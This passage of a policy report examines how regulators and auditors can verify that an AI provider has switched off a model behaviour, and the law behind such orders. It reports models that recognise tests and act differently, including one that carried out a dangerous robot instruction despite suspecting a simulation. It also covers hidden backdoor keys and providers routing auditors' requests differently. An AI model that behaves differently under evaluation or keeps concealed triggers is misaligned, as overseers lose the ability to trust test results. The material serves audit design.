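The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, counting both rises and falls. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. To detect a rise in the refusal rate from *p₁* = 10% to *p₂* = 11%, the tester needs about 14,700 requests in each arm, or 29,400 in total. Larger changes take far fewer requests, about 3,800 in each arm for a rise to 12% and about 700 for a rise to 15%.

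On a service that handles ten million harmless edits a day, even a one-percentage-point rise in the refusal rate would mean 100,000 more refusals a day, perhaps in countries whose governments did not ask for the behaviour to be switched off.

Subtracting the change in one group from the change in the other takes more requests, because all four rates contain random error. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference between the two changes at rates near 10% takes about 29,000 requests for each rate. Sending the same requests before and after the switch-off can reduce this number, because some of the variation between requests cancels out.

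A test that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the rates are equal, because a test with too few requests can miss a real change. Even if both arms of 14,700 requests had a refusal rate of exactly 10%, the data would be compatible with a rise or fall of about 0.7 points. The provider should decide in advance how much change it will tolerate, then check that the whole range of plausible changes falls within that limit.

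### Detecting a change through the interface

Outsiders can also check whether the service has switched to a different model, even if they don't know which behaviours to look for. Asking the model doesn't work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that open models asked for technical details about themselves, such as their size, answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

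An early statistical method comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. A tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service, and the same number from a trusted copy. The program then compares pairs of answers position by position and counts how often the same token appears in the same place:

distance = matches within the service + matches within the copy − 2 × matches between them

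Each term is an average over pairs of answers. If the models are the same, answers from different sources should match as often as answers from the same source, and the distance should be close to zero. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%. In 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11. Each check cost less than a dollar.

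Testers can also get comparison answers without a trusted copy. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same service, and a tester of a scoped rollback could use answers from an account outside the group. This comparison would work for closed models too, and would show whether the service treats the groups differently on ordinary requests, which it shouldn't if the provider has restricted one narrow behaviour.

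The study also gives a reason to expect spillover from training. After the researchers trained a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. The test's power to detect this change was above 50% after a single pass through the training data. The test doesn't measure whether such a change is harmful.

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer requests. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to its minimum. A model should then give the same first word every time, unless its two most likely words are almost exactly tied. The researchers search for short inputs that produce such ties, because even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing.

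Each check sends five of these inputs three times each, for a total of 15 requests. Using one input would give too many false alarms, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to answer with either of two words will give the same word all three times in a quarter of cases. On deliberately altered open models, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 separates changed from unchanged models perfectly. The next-best method that uses only the text scored 0.61 at a similar cost.

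Chauvin and colleagues also watched 53 live services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog directly confirms that one of these was real, because Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The other seven may be unannounced changes or false alarms. The method found no usable ties in about a quarter of the services the researchers searched, and it fails when a service hides the model's reasoning.

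A third approach checks whether a service secretly sends some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It compares this with the surprise expected from that model, adjusts for general differences in settings, and counts the answers whose surprise exceeds the expected level by more than three standard deviations.

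This method could help measure leakage. If the provider says it has moved every covered user to an older version, requests that still reach the new version would show up as odd answers. With 200 requests, the method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When 10% of the answers came from another model, it detected this in at least 69% of trials for 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, but never detected it in one combination.

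To check a scoped rollback with this method, the tester needs the weights of the advertised model, which rules out Claude and other closed models. The method also treats an added system prompt as normal variation between honest services, so it would probably not flag a provider that restricts a group with an instruction.

The table compares the three methods.

| Method | Requests to the service | What the tester needs for comparison | Detection | False alarms |
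|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Answers from a trusted copy, an earlier date or another account | 77.4% median power | 5% |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 for each check, after a search for suitable inputs | Earlier answers from the same service | 0.9 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 | Depend on the chosen threshold |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | The model's weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of answers replaced | At most 6.9% |

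The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. *API-TAIL*'s developers tuned two rival methods to tolerate the same honest variation as theirs, and neither ever detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. One was Gao and colleagues' method. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), compares each answer with many from a local copy, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). The developers adapted both rival methods themselves, so another team should repeat the comparison.

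These methods all compare text. Gao and colleagues leave image generators to future work, so the results don't show that the methods would have worked on Grok's pictures.

Restrictions can weaken within months, as happened with Brazil's election ban and Copilot's filter. To find out when an old test result is out of date, a tester could run a 15-request check for changes every day and repeat the full four-way test when it detects one. The daily check can't confirm that a rollback succeeded. It would also miss changes to a separate filter that leaves ordinary answers untouched, so the full test should follow a fixed schedule as well.

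### Models and providers that recognise a test

A test can understate leakage if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and models can often recognise one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to read records of conversations and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. Four open models scored 0.78 to 0.81, again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and the leading closed models also scored well above chance. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

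*SayDo* (2026), a safety test that includes controlling robots, checks whether models suspect, unprompted, that they are being tested. In dangerous tasks where the researchers could read the models' reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of single exchanges and 6% of longer robot tasks. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not.

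If suspicion caused this whole gap and the model suspected one test in five, testers would measure an unsafe rate of 36% when the rate in real use was 39%. That error is small, but it would grow if the model recognised most tests. The tasks that aroused suspicion may also have been more obviously dangerous, which could explain the gap instead. In one case the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, but it still carried out the dangerous instruction.

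Developers try to detect whether a model recognises tests by comparing its responses in tests and real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports how often Beam mentioned being tested in each. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak test, where Beam mentioned testing more often. This matters for a rollback because testers most need realistic answers to attacks. The report also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

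Using real requests makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute used records of its own staff working with Claude Code. The institute notes that some suspicion may still be unavoidable, because certain dangerous tasks rarely occur outside tests. People sent Grok huge numbers of undressing requests, however, so a provider could replay some of them with the consent of the people pictured.

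*The Evaluation Differential (2026)* recommends limiting the claim to what the test supports. A provider might then say that the behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the test requests that the model didn't mention recognising as tests, rather than saying that the behaviour is off.

Providers can recognise tests too. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could compare incoming requests with known test questions, then send the matches to the proper model and the rest to a cheaper one. A provider could similarly enforce a restriction strictly for known auditors and loosely for everyone else. Auditors can make this harder by writing new requests, spreading them over many accounts and mixing them with everyday questions.

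### Triggers and accounts that testers can't reach

Some behaviours can be hidden so that no feasible amount of input-output testing would find them. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier can hide a trigger in it that changes its decisions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only send inputs and read the results could not feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original.

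Testers have almost no chance of guessing a key like SudoLM's. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so even a ten-token key has about 10⁵¹ possible values. A provider, or an employee acting alone, could deliberately leave such a key in a model that passes every test for the covered group. Accidental failures are usually much easier to find, but outside testing can't rule out a hidden way to switch the behaviour back on.

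Auditors can't pose as every kind of user. An Italian IP address is easy to rent, but the provider may recognise that it belongs to a data centre and treat the account differently from one on a home connection. A realistic account may also need a local phone number and payment card. If the rule applies to residents, the auditor would have to recruit people who live in the region.

Restrictions by age or nationality are even harder to test. An adult tester can enter a teenager's date of birth to check what happens to users who say they are teenagers. But this doesn't test whether OpenAI's age prediction recognises a 15-year-old who claims to be 20, because the prediction depends on months of natural use. Auditors would need real teenagers' accounts, and they couldn't reasonably ask the teenagers to request sexual role-play. If Anthropic had tried to restrict Fable 5 by nationality, an auditor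 would have needed foreign nationals willing to try to get access that the order forbade.

### What inspection can add

Someone with access to the provider's systems can answer questions that outsiders would need thousands of requests to answer. The configuration shows which countries, routes and account types have the restriction, so an inspector can see at once if the phone app is missing from the list. A dated record of changes would also show who altered a setting. Chauvin and colleagues note that rogue employees or bad updates changed Grok's system prompt on X in three incidents in 2025.

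Logs record each request's country label, model version and classifier score. A provider can use them to prove that it applied the restriction to, say, 99.9% of the requests it labelled as Italian. But a user in Italy whom it placed in Switzerland appears in the logs as Swiss, so the provider can't use the logs to count the users its scope signal missed. To estimate their number, it needs volunteers whose location it knows from another source. If it labels all of 300 volunteers correctly, it misses at most about 1% of similar users. People who use a VPN to get around the restriction are unlikely to volunteer, so the estimate mostly excludes them.

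Classifier logs show which requests the filter blocked, but a harmful request misclassified as harmless looks like any other entry. To find these errors, reviewers have to read a random sample of the answers that the filter let through. If they read 3,000 and find no forbidden output, the rate among such answers is probably below 0.1%. Unlike a set of invented test requests, this sample includes hostile requests as often as users really make them, but reviewing it means that strangers read people's private conversations.

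| Who checks | What they can examine | What they could prove | What they could not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user or reporter | Answers on their own accounts | The behaviour still appears | How common it is |
| An outside auditor | Answers to thousands of requests from several accounts | An upper limit for the kinds of request and account tested; that the service has changed | That new attacks or other accounts would fail as rarely |
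| The provider | Settings, logs, classifier scores and weights | To itself, that the restriction ran on requests it labelled as covered | To outsiders, that its records are complete and honest |
| A regulator with access to the systems | The provider's records and answers from its own test accounts | Whether the records match what the service does for those accounts | That nobody has hidden a trigger in the model |

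Technical proof could reduce the need to trust the provider. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify which model ran. These slow the service less than cryptographic proofs, but the provider has to install and support them. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model, which is far too slow for a chatbot. Either method would prove which model produced an answer, but not that the provider had put the user in the right country.

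The best check for a regulator would combine test requests with the provider's logs. The regulator's testers send requests from accounts whose location and age they know, and record the exact times. Inspectors then find the same requests in the logs. If a forbidden picture got through, they can see whether the system gave the account the wrong label, the route had no filter, or the filter scored the request as harmless. The provider needs to know which of these happened, because each calls for a different repair. If a request is missing from the logs, the provider's records are incomplete.

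## Local or global: what the law can order and what each choice costs

Most authorities have power over one territory, while a provider usually runs the same model in many countries. When an authority orders a provider to switch off a behaviour, the provider has to decide whether to do so only where the order applies or for everyone. The choice depends a good deal on how the order defines the group it covers and how many mistakes it allows.

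### Restricting a model under EU law

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, which companies build into many different products, separately from AI systems, which are the finished products. The main power over models is in Article 93, which applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its ordinary duties, mitigate a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (official text, European Commission, *Article 93*).

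Restricting a model's availability is local by definition. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* explains that "making available" means supplying a model for distribution or use on the Union market, so a provider could comply by restricting the model in the EU and leaving it running in Brazil.

The Commission would more likely ask for a mitigation measure, such as a filter, to get a single behaviour switched off. It may do so only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to models with high-impact capabilities. Editing photos to undress people, on the scale seen with Grok, might qualify because the definition includes harm to fundamental rights. The provider could reply that much weaker models can make the same pictures, so the risk isn't specific to powerful ones.

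The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Article 93 sets no failure rate, so a provider could use the dialogue to propose a filter for EU users only, with an agreed rate. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (Springlex, 2024) lets the Commission request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which should include test results and logs.

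National authorities deal with finished products, and under Article 79 they can act against an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must then correct every such system it has made available on the Union market, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system on its own national market, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. A company that refuses may therefore lose access to only one country at first, even though complying would mean making the change across the EU.

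The European Commission's *Article 20* will require providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to correct a system that breaks the rules or "to withdraw it, to disable it, or to recall it". Providers will also have to tell distributors and, where applicable, the businesses that use the system, which should help a restriction reach other companies' apps. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*).

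A geoblock may not always be enough. According to its text in the AGORA database, the Act also covers AI systems from providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. A picture that someone generates in Brazil and uses in France could therefore fall under the Act, even though the provider's location check would not block the request.

### Reporting duties in Europe and China

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must file an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must describe the cause and the corrective actions, and companies must keep the records for at least five years. A provider would have to report a rollback as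 a corrective action, but the summary lists no test to show that the rollback worked.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require more of the provider. According to the same summary, Article 14 requires providers to promptly remove or disable unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media also require them to preserve records.

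The duty to retrain can make a national rule global in practice. Retraining a model changes its answers in every country, unless the provider keeps a second version for use outside China. A filter at the serving layer is much easier to limit to China.

### The legal basis of the Fable 5 order

The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 was an "is informed" letter, which the US Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to control chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

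The letter cites two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

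This could justify keeping the models from those users, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies such as Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. A company makes a "deemed export" if it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought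 the department lacked this power.

The government could argue that access to a model lets foreign laboratories copy it through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though experts can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also considers the argument that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. If so, the department would have a good case for blocking those answers, but it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak before it could justify blocking the whole model.

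Rozenshtein considers the weights the easiest part of a model to treat as an export. The order therefore probably had its strongest legal basis for foreign employees who worked with the weights at Anthropic, and its weakest for ordinary users. Yet Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department's letter of 26 June exempted them, along with a list of organisations and those organisations' foreign employees. Exempting Anthropic's own foreign employees made practical sense, since the company may have needed them to fix the problem.

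No court has ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in June, claiming that the order exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts.

Anthropic objected to the standard and the process but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It argued that every provider's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling a model over one such weakness would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to every provider. It wanted a fair, transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

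David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who supports the government's position, gave a different account. He said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. S&P Global reported that the head of the export bureau later told members of Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". Outsiders would need to see that evaluation to judge whether the evidence justified the order.

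### Who counted as a foreign person

Anthropic described the covered group as foreign nationals, but the letter's wording is broader. It required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Read literally, this could also cover an American using Fable 5 in Paris. Geoblocking the rest of the world might then have been the right way to handle users abroad, but Anthropic would still have had to identify foreign persons inside the United States.

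Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) explains that green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum all count as US persons under these rules, even if they hold foreign passports. If Anthropic had checked passports, it would have wrongly blocked an Indian engineer with a green card, and she would have needed immigration papers to regain access. A company is a foreign person if it is incorporated outside the United States.

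Lawyers nevertheless advised Anthropic's customers to find out which foreign nationals could use the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also told them to check for internal tools that might switch to Fable 5 automatically, and to record when they cut off access and which model they used instead. Those records would be a customer's best proof of compliance.

Employers have to be careful with these checks because US law generally forbids them to hire or fire people on the basis of citizenship or immigration status. Investigators have found employers who broke this law because they misunderstood export controls, according to the US Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). A company that needs to restrict one tool should therefore keep the access check separate from hiring decisions.

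CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not itself require a general shutdown. But Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the sentence defining the restriction makes no exception for occasional mistakes despite reasonable efforts to comply. Since Anthropic couldn't reliably tell who was a foreign person, a global shutdown was the only safe way to comply. If the order had restricted access only by location, Anthropic could probably have used a geoblock. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* also describes a geographic restriction as technically simpler than one based on nationality.

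### How many French users Yahoo could find

A French court dealt with a similar problem in May 2000, when it ordered Yahoo to prevent people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi objects on its American website. Displaying such objects was an offence in France but legal in the United States. Yahoo said no technology could do what the court wanted, so the court appointed experts, including Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reprints their findings.

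The experts took the order to cover French citizens as well as anybody connecting from France. IP addresses could help identify only the second group. The French association of internet providers reported that 20.57% of connections went through providers whose addresses couldn't be recognised as French, which left 79.43% that could be. Its members served 87% of people who connected from home. Multiplying 79.43% by 87% gives 69%, which is presumably how the experts arrived at their estimate that Yahoo could identify about 70% of users in France.

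Most of the exceptions came from international companies. AOL's French customers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia, where the network that AOL used had its headquarters. Other people hid their address with an anonymiser, an early equivalent of a VPN. The experts suggested that Yahoo ask users it couldn't locate to declare their nationality, and that it store the answer on their computers.

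Religion News Service (2000) reported that the experts expected the measures to be 90% effective with such declarations. If this means 90% of French users, the declarations would have had to identify about two thirds of the 30% whom the IP address missed. This seems optimistic, because someone who wanted to see the auctions could lie.

The court confirmed its order on 20 November and gave Yahoo three months to comply. It noted that Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so it could recognise at least some of them. The court thus accepted a filter that would miss many users. Yahoo also had to use keywords, according to Pinsent Masons, and the experts had considered refusing any search containing "Nazi" from users identified as French. That would also have blocked people looking for history books.

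The experts warned that their 70% estimate might not hold as providers became more international and users more protective of their privacy. Nabi and colleagues found that IP addresses now show the right country for nearly all ordinary users. IP addresses still fail for people who hide their location.

Yahoo also fought the French order in the United States. In 2001 a federal court held that the order violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and couldn't be enforced there. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2004 because the lower court had no jurisdiction over the French groups that had sued Yahoo, according to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*. A government that orders a foreign provider to restrict something may therefore have difficulty enforcing the order in the provider's home country.

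### Google v CNIL

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered global removal in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019). Under EU law, people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. The French data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove such links from every version of its search engine.

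The court ruled that EU law required Google to remove the links only from the versions of its search engine for the member states. It accepted that search results outside the EU can affect people inside it, and that this would justify EU lawmakers in requiring worldwide removal. But many other countries don't recognise a right to have links removed, or take a different approach to it (headnotes, IPPT, *Google v CNIL*, 2019).

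EU law doesn't prohibit worldwide removal, so national authorities can order it. CNIL's *Right to be forgotten* says the authority may do so when this is justified to protect someone's rights.

Google also had to address the risk that users in the EU would switch to a foreign version. The ruling, reprinted in *Google v. CNIL* (2020), calls for measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" them from reaching the links. Measures can meet this standard even if some users still get through. A geoblock based on IP addresses might therefore be enough, even though a VPN can get around it. The court, however, left it to the French courts to judge Google's measures.

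A court might tolerate less leakage from an image model than from a search engine. When an image model fails to refuse, it creates a new picture and possibly a new victim, whereas a link that a search engine fails to remove leads to a page that already exists.

### Should one country's rule apply everywhere?

The best reason to withdraw a behaviour locally is that countries disagree about what should be legal. Brazil bars chatbots from recommending election candidates. If a provider applied this ban worldwide, voters elsewhere would lose the advice because of a rule they had no say in. A provider that did this with every national rule would follow the strictest one on each subject.

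But a country may lack a law against something only because its parliament is slow, not because it decided to allow it. X's geoblock on bikini pictures applied only where they were already illegal, so people elsewhere had to wait for their lawmakers to act. The argument from disagreement is therefore strong for election advice, where governments have reasons to differ, but weak for pictures that undress strangers, which hardly anybody defends.

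A local withdrawal also lets more people keep using the behaviour lawfully. The Fable 5 shutdown shows how much harm a global withdrawal can do. In the view of CEPA, an American think tank, an order meant to stop cyberattacks ended up hurting the people who defend against them.

However, a provider may have little reason to make a local restriction precise. If a restriction affects only 2% of its users, the cheapest response may be to switch off all image editing for them, and the provider may never build a better filter. Anthropic spent weeks refining Fable 5's biology filter, but that filter was blocking health questions from users everywhere. An authority can reduce this problem by asking how many harmless requests the provider refuses, as well as how many harmful ones it misses.

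Supporters of global withdrawal point out that the harm crosses borders, because users abroad can still digitally undress people in photos from a country with a geoblock. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) argues that governments are tackling the same harms separately and need common minimum rules.

Almost anything online can cross a border, though, so any government could use this argument alone to justify regulating the whole internet. The EU court agreed that foreign search results affect Europeans but did not require worldwide removal. To justify a global withdrawal, an authority should also show that the harm is serious or that most countries would want to prevent it.

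A provider that withdraws a behaviour globally doesn't have to determine who is covered, so it can act at once and without collecting passports or selfies. But people outside the covered group lose the behaviour too, because the provider can't identify the people inside it. Governments can also gain power from this. The Commerce Department's order was about exports and foreign persons, but it in effect took Fable 5 away from Americans at home as well. A global withdrawal doesn't affect downloaded copies.

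A global switch-off is also easier to check than a local one. A tester can use an ordinary account in any country, and a single forbidden output proves a failure wherever the user is. But there is no unaffected group to compare with, so spillover is harder to tell apart from the effects of other updates.

### Withdrawing globally first and narrowing later

A provider can also withdraw a behaviour everywhere first, then restore it outside the covered group once it can reliably tell users apart. Whether this is sensible depends on how severe the harm is, whether people can undo it, and how well the scope signal identifies who is covered. The table compares two invented cases on these factors. In each case, one country orders the provider to switch the behaviour off.

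| | Detailed help with making a dangerous virus | Recommending brands of prescription medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | One success could kill many people in any country | A patient may ask for a needlessly expensive drug |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo an outbreak, but most researchers can wait for an answer | A doctor can correct a poor choice |
| Scope signal | Location is almost useless, because an attacker can use a VPN or live elsewhere | An IP address is right for nearly everyone, and few people will bother to evade it |
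| Better first step | Withdraw everywhere | Withdraw in the one country |

For the medicine rule, suppose the service has 50 million users, 2 million of them in the country with the ban, and one user in 20 asks for such a recommendation each week. A global withdrawal would deny 2.4 million people a lawful answer each week. A local withdrawal that missed 1% of the country's users would let 1,000 people a week get a forbidden answer. Withdrawing globally would be worthwhile only if one forbidden answer did as much harm as 2,400 lost lawful ones. If evasion raised the missed share to 10%, the ratio would still be 240 to one.

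For the virus, suppose that each week people outside the country send ten malicious requests and 5,000 legitimate ones that the filter would also block. A local withdrawal would stop none of the malicious requests, while a global one would stop all ten but block 500 legitimate requests for each. That tradeoff is reasonable when a single success could kill thousands.

The provider should not later limit the virus restriction to certain countries, since that would let attackers elsewhere try again. It should instead restore access to laboratories it has checked, much as Anthropic did when it returned Mythos 5 to named organisations. It should act quickly, because some of the blocked researchers may be working on vaccines. Any assessment of severity has to include the harm caused by withdrawing access, which can be large for a tool that both attackers and defenders use.

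A poor scope signal does not by itself justify starting with a global switch-off. If the medicine rule covered a country's citizens instead of the people in it, the provider would miss many citizens abroad and wrongly restrict many visitors. Neither mistake would do much harm, so a local restriction would still be better if the law required only reasonable efforts. If the law punished the provider for every citizen it missed, as the Fable 5 letter seemed to threaten for every foreign person, the provider would probably switch the behaviour off for everyone. An authority that wants a local withdrawal should therefore state in its order how much leakage it will accept and what evidence it expects.

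The second step may also never happen. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to get Fable 5 back, and the government still lifted the controls only after 18 days of negotiation and repairs. A provider has far less reason to restore a behaviour that earns it nothing or has embarrassed it. An end date would help. After that date, the behaviour would return outside the covered group unless the provider or the authority gave reasons to keep it off.

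Some of the harm from a global withdrawal remains after the provider reverses it. An article in Lawfare argues that the Fable 5 episode damaged trust among users around the world, and that the damage will be hard to repair. The Japanese company Sakana soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".
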